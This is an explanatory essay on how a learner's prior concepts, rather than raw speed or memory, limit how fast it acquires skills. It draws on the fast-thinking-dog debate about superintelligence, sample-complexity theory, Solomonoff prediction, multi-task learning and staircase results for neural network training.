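# How prior concepts limit the speed at which a learner acquires new skills

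## The question: can speed or memory replace what a learner already knows?

People, animals and machines build new skills on something they already have: the design of their brain or program, knowledge from earlier learning, or simpler skills that the new one draws on. A learner's prior concepts are whatever it has at the start that narrows what it must consider. Its experience is the examples, trials and feedback it gets while it learns. Computers have made speed and memory easy to get, and researchers have argued for decades, often using a dog as the example, about how far these can make up for missing prior concepts.

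In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life would "add up to any human insight" for a dog whose mind had been sped up enormously. He evidently doubted it, though he expected greater-than-human machine intelligence and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used the dog to separate two ideas that people tend to confuse. "Weak superhumanity" was his name for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He thought even this would be formidable. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge added that the result might be different for a dog's mind that was "cleverly rewired" before being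 sped up.

The chess example comes from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a faster-thinking dog is "still unlikely to play chess". The "fast thinking dog" is one of his six arguments against a technological singularity, in which a machine that can redesign itself grows exponentially in intelligence and soon leaves humans far behind. Walsh rejected this runaway growth, but in the same paper he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He also thought speed was useful, since faster computers had let AI systems learn sooner and from larger data sets. But he argued that human intelligence depends on many other things, including years of experience and training, and that it is not clear a higher clock speed lets a machine skip those years. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a stronger version of the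 argument, in which the dog will never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thinks. That is much harder to defend than Walsh's "unlikely".

### Yampolskiy's reply

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He grants that the dog argument is intuitive, because nobody has trained a dog to play chess, but he wants an experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic. With different methods and longer training, teachers have helped people with learning disabilities, whom others had given up on, learn very complex behaviour. Perhaps, then, a dog with thousands of years of lessons would play decent chess.

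In the second example, the pupils had both more time and better teaching, so we can't credit the extra time alone.

Yampolskiy also gives an example from hardware. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow for live speech recognition, but a sped-up version can do it. Speed alone is enough here because the speech-recognition program already exists and contains what its programmers knew about speech. Even the slow chip could eventually process a recording, if it had enough memory. The dog has no chess program, so speeding up its brain would not enable it to play.

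He acknowledges an objection to his view, which is that language and some other abilities may depend on brain structures that a dog largely lacks. If so, no amount of schooling would give a dog these abilities, and it would need millions of years of evolution instead. He responds by citing people who lacked most of their brain tissue but had nearly normal abilities, and patients whose brains compensated for serious damage. These cases are decent evidence that functions can be located in different parts of a human brain, but much weaker evidence about dogs, because all of those brains developed as human brains.

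His last point is the hardest to dispute. Until somebody runs the experiment on an accurately simulated dog, everyone is speculating. Such a simulation is a long way off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives about 140,000 neurons for the adult fruit fly and about 70 million for the adult mouse, and it still lists gaps between current work and an emulation of either. Dogs are not among the five species it covers. To test learning, a simulation would also have to reproduce how a brain changes as it learns.

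Even if somebody ran this thought experiment as a real one and the dog failed to learn chess, the result would be hard to interpret. The experiment speeds up the dog's mind but leaves its brain structure, teaching and experience unchanged. A dog that knows no chess after a thousand years might have a brain that cannot support the game, might have had a poor teacher, or might never have seen a chessboard. The failure would show that the dog lacked something besides speed, but not what it lacked or how much speed would help a learner that had it.

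"Faster" is also ambiguous, because the agent, its environment, or both could speed up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter considers each case for any agent in any environment. If both speed up by the same factor, nothing changes between them, and only an outside clock would show the difference. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information per action but has less time to reason about it. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, but information seems to arrive more slowly. A dog that thinks a thousand times faster than normal, and is shown one chess position a minute, would wait nearly 17 hours of its own time between positions. Vinge and Yampolskiy could both be right, because they describe different experiments. Vinge's dog gets a thousand years of ordinary dog life, while Yampolskiy's gets thousands of years of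 chess lessons, which require a trainer (or a simulated one) as fast as the dog.

Few people dispute that dogs and people differ in something other than speed. Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, even if it is hard to say exactly why. The dispute is about a fast learner that starts out more capable than a dog. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his distinction between a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human does but faster, and a "quality superintelligence", which does things that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom holds that either could eventually lead to the other. This is plausible if the fast mind can do research, because it can then spend its extra time designing a better mind. Everitt and colleagues treat the possibility of brain emulation as a point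 against the dog argument for a similar reason. They cite Bostrom's figure of a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, which would do more than a millennium of mental work in a day, though the value of that work would depend a great deal on who was doing it.

### Three meanings of "quickly"

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks what "learning quickly" means, because people use the phrase for at least three quantities.

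Speed can mean sample efficiency, which is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who uses a new word correctly after hearing it twice has learned quickly in this sense, and so has a player who works out an unfamiliar game in a handful of moves, the kind of task used to test AI systems in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Speed can also mean learning with few computing steps, however many examples there were, or in little calendar time. A learner can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another, as when a language model is trained in months on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

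An invented case shows how the three fit together. A robot is learning to pick up a cup. Each attempt takes 10 seconds of real movement, after which a processor spends 1 second working out what to change, and the robot needs 10,000 attempts. If N is the number of attempts, w the time each one takes in the world, c the computing steps per attempt, v the processor's speed in steps per second, and p the number of robots working side by side (each with its own processor), then the calendar time T is

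$$T = \frac{N\,(w + c/v)}{p}$$

With one robot this comes to 110,000 seconds, or about 31 hours. A processor a thousand times faster would cut the computing from nearly 3 hours to 10 seconds, and the total to about 28 hours. No processor could bring the total below that, because the robot would still have to make 10,000 attempts at 10 seconds each.

Other changes do shorten the time. Ten robots that pool their results make the same total number of attempts but finish in about 3 hours, provided that no attempt has to wait for the outcome of another. A robot that already knew something about cups and gripping, and so needed only 100 attempts, would finish in 18 minutes on the original slow processor. Prior concepts save calendar time in this way, by reducing the number of attempts needed, and learning theory gives formal limits on how few examples are enough.

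A simulator could also replace the robot. If each simulated attempt takes a hundredth of a second, 10,000 attempts take 100 seconds. The processor then limits the speed of learning, and a faster chip would help a lot. But whoever writes the simulator must already know how cups slide and fingers grip, so the simulator is itself prior knowledge in a form that a computer can run. Where that knowledge is wrong, the robot will rapidly practise the wrong thing.

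In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), Kevin Kelly coined "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He objects that experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. He argues that simulations have the same limit, because people must still test them against the real thing at its own pace.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts the premise but resists the conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI systems that work at 10 to 100 times human speed and lists what would hold them back, including the speed of the outside world and a need for data that more intelligence cannot supply. Particle physicists, he points out, have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Still, he expects these limits to loosen over time. A clever enough researcher might find a way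 to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or get the bigger particle accelerator built sooner. In the formula, such a researcher lowers N or w. This argument does answer Kelly, but it depends on the researcher having a better idea about how to experiment, and the dog was meant to raise the question of whether extra speed produces better ideas.

The case for speed looks strongest in mathematics, because a mathematician can check most results without waiting for a physical experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that fast AI systems, running in parallel, could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered only five years ago. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since w is close to zero. How much a given learner would gain from that time remains an open question.

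### Three kinds of prior concept

"What a learner already knows" is a loose phrase too, and it covers things that a learner comes by in quite different ways.

Built-in structure is the design a learner has before it learns anything, such as the plan by which a brain grows or the wiring diagram that engineers choose for a neural network. Practice works within this design. Changing it takes evolution, engineering, or the kind of rewiring Vinge describes.

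Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, draws on psychological research that explains expertise by mental representations, structures in the mind that let an expert see what a situation means and what to expect next. A firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire knows at once which cues to watch. A novice has to reason through the options and often does badly anyway, because he cannot tell what matters. Knowledge from earlier experience therefore saves computation, and a fast learner without it may use much of that speed considering options an expert would ignore.

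Sotala stresses that people need feedback on their practice to build these representations. He reproduces a 1992 comparison of professions in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stock brokers and clinical psychologists perform poorly despite their experience. Forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right, but an intelligence analyst may never find out. Without that feedback, more years of practice, or the same years at a higher clock speed, do little to help. Still, Sotala finds no good lower limit on the time an AI would need to reach superhuman ability, and he thinks days or weeks remain plausible.

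Component skills are the simpler skills that make up a more complex one. Long multiplication requires single-digit products and carrying. Chess requires at least telling the pieces apart, holding a position in mind and imagining the opponent's reply. A dog might learn to tell the pieces apart, but it probably couldn't imagine the opponent's reply. Component skills are worth treating separately from knowledge because a learner can have all of them and still fail to combine them, and because a teacher can often teach them one at a time.

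Memory mostly affects learned knowledge. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity (2025)* argues that an AI can in principle draw on everything humans know, while one person grasps only a fraction, and that it keeps what it has learned, so nobody has to repeat the long training that each new human expert needs. This is a large advantage for skills that somebody has already mastered and written down. But it amounts to giving the learner more prior knowledge, which helps only if the learner can use it. For example, a dog that could recall every master chess game would still not know what the pieces were for.

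### How a language model learns

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that might come next.

Engineers choose the network's design and start it with random weights. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. The training program runs through trillions of tokens of text, and at each point it checks the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. The program works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, then makes that change. The model picks up a good deal of grammar and chemistry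 without being taught either as such, because they help to predict text.

The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but often makes a poor assistant. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model writes answers to a problem, a scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or that runs tests on code. If only success is rewarded and the model never succeeds, the training program has no successful answers to make more likely.

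Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It works from its context window, the text it can process at once, including the user's question, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The model can still improve at a task within that window. If a user gives it the rules of a newly invented card game and a few sample hands, it may play passably. Researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement is lost when the text leaves the window, unless somebody saves the text and puts it back.

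The network's design is its built-in structure, and its weights hold the knowledge and component skills it learned in pre-training. Experience of a new task comes through the context window or further rounds of RL. Engineers can build a close counterpart to the fast-thinking dog by running the same weights on chips ten times as fast. The model computes the same probabilities for the same text, and its answers arrive sooner. If developers use the time saved for longer reasoning, more attempts or more training, the answers can change.

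## Learning theory: how prior knowledge sets the number of examples needed

Faster chips don't give a model more evidence, and a learner needs a minimum amount of evidence. Suppose one player picks one of N rules at random, and another has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. One answer can distinguish two rules, two answers can distinguish four, and k answers can distinguish $2^k$. To be sure of the rule, the second player therefore needs at least $\log_2 N$ answers on average. She may guess the rule early, but over many games wrong guesses add more questions than lucky guesses save.

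With $2^{100}$ rules, she needs at least 100 answers on average. If she already knows enough to rule out all but $2^{10}$ (1,024) of them, 10 answers are enough, provided she can find questions that each halve the remaining rules. Her prior knowledge replaces the 90 answers she would otherwise have needed to narrow the rules that far. Thinking a thousand times faster would not reduce the number of answers she needs, since it only shortens the time between questions. The AI researcher François Chollet includes this trade-off in his definition of intelligence, which discounts a learner's skill according to the prior knowledge and experience behind it.

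An answer with 1,024 possible values can provide as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, and a photograph contains millions of bits, so a single "example" may provide a lot of information. Prior knowledge can also be wrong. If the player dismissed the true rule at the start, no number of answers will lead her to it.

### Why a learner needs some bias

Most learners must predict cases they have not seen, which is harder than what the player in the game has to do. Suppose a clinic records three yes-or-no symptoms, which makes eight possible combinations. A rule for diagnosing a disease assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are $2^8$, or 256, possible rules. After a learner has seen the right diagnosis for five of the combinations, eight rules still fit. For each of the three remaining combinations, four of these rules give a yes and four give a no, so the learner has no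 reason to prefer either answer, however long it thinks.

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell argued that a learner that treats every rule consistent with its examples as equally good can only repeat what it has seen. To generalize to new cases, it needs a bias, which Mitchell defined as any basis for choosing one rule over another besides consistency with the examples. Knowledge of the subject and a preference for simple rules are both biases in this sense.

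David Wolpert turned this into a "no free lunch" theorem in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result: averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right. A learner that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others. People often conclude that there can be no general-purpose learner, and that each field needs a learner with specialist knowledge built in.

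That conclusion depends on the averaging, which gives a problem whose labels are pure noise the same weight as one with a pattern. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, assuming that all labellings are equally likely already implies that training data are no evidence about future cases. In the clinic, this assumption means that the right diagnosis for one combination of symptoms is no guide to the right diagnosis for any other, however similar, which nobody who runs a clinic believes.

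Goldblum and colleagues quantify the objection using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. At most about one in 500,000 random strings has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, however long the strings are. But when the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and ordinary tables of data, the labels usually took up far less space than random labels would.

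They also tested whether a bias has to suit its subject by training networks designed for images on tables of data, such as airline delays, rearranged as images even though the numbers had no spatial layout. The networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove that much of their accuracy would carry over to new cases. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences with simple formulas, and so did language models with random, untrained weights. So the theorem does establish that a learner needs a bias, but the bias can be as broad as a preference for short explanations. Such a broad bias is enough for fast learning only if it saves enough examples.

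### How many examples are enough

The standard way to count examples comes from the "probably approximately correct" model of learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Examples arrive at random from some source, each with its correct label. The learner has a hypothesis class H, the set of rules it is able to consider, and the true rule is somewhere in it. After m examples the learner picks any rule that agrees with all of them. It will probably do well if

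$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where |H| is the number of rules in the class, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the highest error rate we will accept on new cases from the same source, and δ is the chance we will accept of getting a worse rule than that.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule agrees with one random example is below 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees with m of them is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

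If we accept 5% errors and a 5% chance of failure, $2^{100}$ rules require about 1,447 examples and $2^{10}$ rules require 199. Because the formula contains the logarithm of |H|, prior knowledge must eliminate all but a tiny fraction of the rules to save many examples. Cutting the number of rules by a factor of $2^{90}$ saves 1,248 examples, while halving it saves about 14. Knowing what kind of rule to look for can therefore save far more examples than a vague hint about the task.

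These numbers of examples are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. Suppose every rule in the class is a cut-off, such as "a patient has a fever above this temperature", and the scale is so fine that there are $2^{100}$ possible cut-offs. The formula still gives 1,447 examples, but 74 are enough for the same accuracy and confidence. One healthy patient at 37.2 degrees rules out every cut-off below that. The formula overestimates the number needed because it counts each rule separately, even when many are nearly the same.

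A better measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For temperature cut-offs, d is 1, because a single temperature can fall on either side of a cut-off, but no cut-off labels the lower of two temperatures a fever and the higher one healthy. If a class contains every possible labelling of 100 cases, d is 100.

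With this measure there is a lower limit as well. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that for any learner at all, some source of examples and some rule in the class will force it to use at least about

$$c\,\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, where c is a small constant. Steve Hanneke showed in 2016 that a suitable learner needs no more than a larger constant times the same quantity, so the two limits match apart from the constants. The VC dimension therefore governs how much data a learner needs in the worst case, and no processor speed appears in the formula.

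The 100 cases with arbitrary labels show why. The learner can only guess the label of a case it has not seen, with a 50% chance of being right. If all the cases are equally common, it must see 90 of them to bring its average error down to 5%. This takes about 230 random examples, because many are repeats. If one case turns up 80% of the time and the other 99 equally share the rest, the learner needs about 340. An infinitely fast learner would need just as many, because the labels it has seen give no information about the others.

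### When computation costs nothing

So far a rule has been either in the class or out of it. A learner can instead consider every rule but trust some more than others at the start. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R(h) is the error rate of rule h on new cases, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error rate on the n examples seen, and P(h) is the weight the learner gave h before seeing any examples. This formula is more cautious than the earlier one because it allows for cases where no rule fits perfectly. After 1,447 examples, with δ still at 0.05, a rule with an initial weight of $2^{-10}$ will have a true error rate within 6 percentage points of the observed one. For a rule with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the margin is 16 points. The learner can do well even when the class of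 rules is infinite, if it initially put enough weight on the right rule.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every rule that a computer program can express. His predictor gives a program that is L bits long an initial weight of $2^{-L}$, so shorter programs count for more. It predicts the next bit in a sequence by combining the predictions of all the programs that fit the sequence so far, in proportion to their weights. No real computer can run this predictor, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever give an answer. As a thought experiment, it corresponds to the fast-thinking dog with infinite speed and a flawless method of reasoning.

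The predictor still makes mistakes, but at most K of them, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true sequence. The weights of all the programs initially sum to at most 1. Each time the predictor is wrong, programs with at least half the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit, and they drop out. After M mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most $2^{-M}$. The true program never drops out, and its weight is $2^{-K}$, so M cannot exceed K. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sources that involve chance, where the predictor's squared errors sum to at most about 0.35K on average.

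The predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence with a 100-bit program, and could make up to a million on one with a million-bit program. Some sequences with long programs do lead to many mistakes. For example, if a sequence starts with K coin tosses, which its program stores, every predictor will get about half of them wrong.

K depends on the programming language. If a rule uses a routine that takes 1,000 bits to write out, its program is roughly 1,000 bits shorter in a language that already has the routine, and the limit on mistakes falls by the same amount. A prior concept works much like a built-in routine. But the predictor needs no specialist concepts to start learning. With unlimited computation and enough data, it will learn any computable rule, and missing concepts only increase the amount of data it needs.

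Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, proposes the stronger hypothesis that an agent can learn efficiently only if it starts with the right "microconcepts" (pieces of information about its environment), and that it can acquire missing ones only by blind trial and error. The agents he considers must learn by acting in the world, but they have unlimited memory, and he ignores how many computing steps they take. He estimates that an agent starting from nothing would need around $10^{17}$ years of trials to become able to learn what a person learns in 25 years.

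Raj offers this as a thesis, without proof, and the estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agent must find useful information by chance in blocks of 30 bits. With blocks of 10 bits, his formula gives a total about 350,000 times smaller. The second is that the agent gets no guidance until it has a complete block, though a learner that can tell when it is getting closer needs far fewer trials.

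### Sharing the cost among many tasks

A learner can also get its bias from earlier tasks. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, works out how many examples this saves. His learner meets a series of related tasks, such as telling the letter A from all other characters, then B, and so on. It looks through a family of hypothesis classes for one that contains a good rule for every task it has practised, and afterwards it considers only that class. With handwriting, it might discover that small shifts and rotations don't change which character something is, which helps with every letter.

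In Baxter's neural-network version, a shared part of the network turns each input into k features, using W adjustable weights. Each task then needs only a simple rule for combining the features. If the learner practises n tasks together, the number of examples that is enough for each of them grows in proportion to

$$k + \frac{W}{n}$$

Every task pays for its own rule, and all of them split the bill for the features. Take a network with 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, and ignore the constant factors, which Baxter's formula leaves open:

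| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 | 100,100,000 |

Once the learner has good features, it needs only about 10 examples to learn a new task of the same kind. Someone who watched only the last task would think the learner was remarkably fast, although it had already seen 110,000 examples of other things.

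Baxter's theorem guarantees that the features will suit *new* tasks, as well as the ones the learner practised, only if the number of practice tasks grows with W. In the example, that means something like 10,000 tasks. With only 100, the learner might have found features that happen to work only for those tasks. The new task must also come from the same environment as the practice tasks, so practice on handwriting brings no guarantee about faces.

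These are mostly upper limits, so a real learner may need less. But for features that are either on or off, Baxter also proves a lower limit of the same form on the number of examples per task. He also reports an experiment that fits the theory, in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 characters that were not used in training.

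Somebody still has to supply the family of classes the learner chooses from, which Baxter calls its "hyper-bias". If the family contains only the class of all possible rules, the learner has no smaller class to choose, so practice won't narrow its search. Baxter argues that a hyper-bias is often much easier to supply than the bias itself. An engineer who doesn't know which features matter in handwriting can still guess that only a few do, and let the network find them.

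### *That Alien Message*

All these limits are measured in examples or bits, and a cheap camera delivers millions of bits a second. They therefore leave room for the bold claim that a mind that thinks fast and well enough might get nearly everything it needs from a glance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker in binary code at one bit a second. After a month and a half, astronomers have a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and they wait ten years for the next one. Earth has many people as able as Einstein, and from a handful of grids they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders think far more slowly and never suspect it. Yudkowsky's point is that even Einstein was nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam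 would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

Yudkowsky accepts the counting limit and says that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. But he objects that people hear "there is a limit" and assume it must be close to what humans manage. The arithmetic supports him. A webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, has more than 7 million bits, and the equations of general relativity are much shorter than that. If every bit bore on the question, one frame would be more than enough to identify them.

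In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of the bits in a webcam's output have nothing to do with gravity. Successive frames of a falling apple mostly repeat each other, and after twenty frames the next adds very little. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on produces a huge file that contains no information about the room. Yudkowsky agrees that bits add nothing if they are redundant or uncorrelated with the question, so the dispute is about how much of the webcam's output consists of such bits.

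Inferring Newton's theory of gravity from a video of falling apples depends almost entirely on prior knowledge. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only a few trillionths of a newton. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. On video, two falling apples just go down side by side. An observer who did not know that there was a planet under them could explain this in many ways, such as by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship or that the ground pulls on everything equally.

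Probability theory gives the argument a sharper form. If A and B are two theories and D is the data, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds between the theories after the data arrive. The right side is the odds beforehand, multiplied by a fraction that compares how well each theory predicted the data. If both predict the same pixels, this fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels for an apple at any resolution a webcam has, so neither a million more frames nor a million more years to think about them would change the odds. Physicists told the theories apart with observations such as the Sun's bending of starlight, an angle of 1.75 arcseconds, which they could photograph only during an eclipse.

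titotal attacks a somewhat stronger claim than the one in the story. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a decently high probability, whereas the text requires only that it be "under direct consideration". The weaker claim may well be true, but it is also much less impressive. Solomonoff's predictor has every computable theory under consideration before the first frame arrives. To act on a theory, a mind has to know that it is better than its rivals, and for that it needs data on which they disagree.

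The people in the story also rely on prior knowledge and new data. They start with all of human mathematics, physics and cryptography. After ten years of thinking about the first grid, they have two leading theories. The first 128 bits of the second grid, which take about two minutes to arrive, are enough to rule one out, and the third grid forces a major revision of the other. The story works better as an illustration of how far a learner can go on little data when it has rich concepts and plenty of time. titotal hardly disputes that, and says that an AI with the same evidence as physicists could have found their laws far faster than they did.

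### Choosing the questions

A learner that can arrange its own observations may need far fewer of them than one that only watches, because it can get information relevant to its question. Henry Cavendish measured the strength of gravity in the 1790s by setting up an experiment in which almost nothing else could move his instrument. As titotal describes it, he used a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

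The cut-off rule shows how much a learner can reduce the number of examples it needs by choosing them itself. Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner wants to locate it to within 0.001. If it gets labelled points at random and guesses the middle of the gap where the cut-off must be, it needs about 1,500 points to be 95% sure of succeeding. If it chooses the points, it can ask first about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Nine questions shrink the gap to 1/512, and the middle of that gap is less than 0.001 from the cut-off. Ten times the precision takes ten times as many random points, but only three or four more questions.

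The counting limit still applies to a learner that chooses its own questions, because the player in the guessing game could already ask whatever she liked. Choosing questions can bring a learner closer to the limit, if the rules allow it. With the 100 arbitrary labels, a learner that picks its own cases avoids repeats, so it needs only 90 cases instead of about 230, but it can't manage with fewer. A combination lock is harder still. If it has $2^{100}$ settings, each failed attempt eliminates just one, so even the best strategy has to try half of them on average.

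A learner also needs prior concepts to choose good questions. It should start in the middle of the scale only if it knows it is looking for a cut-off. Cavendish knew to put a heavy ball next to a light one because Newton had published the law of gravitation more than a century before. Even a well-chosen question can take a long time to answer. An apple falls in under a second, while an eclipse may be years away, so a learner that makes fewer observations may have to spend much longer on each.

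## Learning theory: what extra computation can and cannot replace

A learner that doesn't know which examples to ask for can still get good ones from a teacher. In *Learning*, a lecture from his artificial intelligence course at MIT, Patrick Winston (2010) described a program he had written early in his career that learned what an arch is from children's blocks. The teacher showed it two upright blocks supporting a third and called this an arch, then showed it a "near miss" in which the uprights no longer supported the top block and said this was not an arch. Support was the only difference between the two descriptions, so the program made it a requirement. From another near miss, in which the uprights touched, it learned that they must not. Three more arches, one with a red top, one with a blue top and one with a wedge for a top, taught it to ignore the top's colour and accept either shape.

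The program could learn from single examples because it already had the concepts of supporting and touching, and because each example differed from its current description of an arch in only one respect. If a near miss had differed in four respects, the program could not have determined which difference mattered.

Winston thought of students in the same way. He pictured a person's knowledge as a network of pieces linked by prerequisites, with a "wavefront" at its outer edge. If a student's mistake is far behind the wavefront, a reminder is enough, and if it is far beyond, the teacher should leave it for later. The time to teach is when the mistake is on the wavefront, because the student then has everything needed for the next step. Two decades earlier, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had made a similar point in *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989). He argued that learning programs stopped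 learning before becoming generally intelligent because most learning occurs "at the fringe of what we already know".

Both remarks amount to the maxim that you can learn only what you almost know already. The maxim is hard to test because it doesn't specify how close "almost" is. Mathematicians have since found a way to measure that closeness for one kind of learner, a neural network that starts with random weights.

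### Staircases and leaps

Suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs, each of them +1 or −1 at random, like the results of 1,000 coin tosses. It has to predict a number that depends on only four of the inputs, $z_1$ to $z_4$, but it has no information about which four. Here are two versions of the task:

$$A = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

$$B = z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

B is +1 if an even number of the four inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. A learner that looks at three or fewer of the inputs learns nothing about B, because any input it left out can flip the answer.

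A is much easier to approach. It averages 1 when $z_1$ is +1 and −1 when $z_1$ is −1, so $z_1$ stands out from the other 999 inputs. Once the learner has found $z_1$, it can multiply A by it. Since $z_1^2$ is always 1, this gives

$$z_1A = 1 + z_2 + z_2z_3 + z_2z_3z_4$$

and now $z_2$ stands out in the same way. The learner can go on to find $z_3$ and then $z_4$.

Training a neural network has a similar effect, though the network doesn't do this algebra. As in pre-training, the program makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error, a method called stochastic gradient descent. In the "online" version, it uses each example only once. With task A, the changes favour $z_1$ strongly from the start, but with task B, the pull towards the four relevant inputs is only about $d^{-3/2}$ at first, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that is about one part in 32,000. A rule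 of thumb in statistics is that detecting a signal of size $s$ in noise of size 1 takes about $1/s^2$ observations. Here that means about $d^3$ examples, or a billion for 1,000 inputs.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions like A, which they named staircases because each term adds one input to the term before. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then extended the idea to staircases with missing steps. To find the "leap" of a target, write it as a sum of products and put the products in whatever order keeps the steps smallest. The leap L is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds to the ones before it. By their conjecture, online training takes on the order of

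$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Order of steps | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | $d$ | 1,000 |
| $z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 2 | $d$ | 1,000 |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |

The same four-way product takes about a million times as many steps to learn without its three lower terms. Restoring only $z_1z_2$ recovers nearly all of the saving, because the network can then find the inputs two at a time. The last column omits constant factors, which could be large, so the ratios are more informative than the numbers themselves.

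The lower terms work like component skills. They are all in the target from the start, and the network learns the easy ones first without having to be taught them in order. In an experiment with 30 inputs, 10 of them relevant, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on a full staircase and on its top term alone. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, term by term from the bottom, but did no better than guessing on the product alone.

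In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a target with uneven steps. The target had 100 inputs and four terms, which were the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs. The error dropped suddenly each time the network found a new group of inputs, and stayed flat for long stretches in between. During a flat stretch, an observer could easily conclude that the network had learned all it could. The paper also proves that, for certain targets with a single term, if the first layer's training stops well short of the required time, the last layer cannot fit the target at all, even with unlimited examples.

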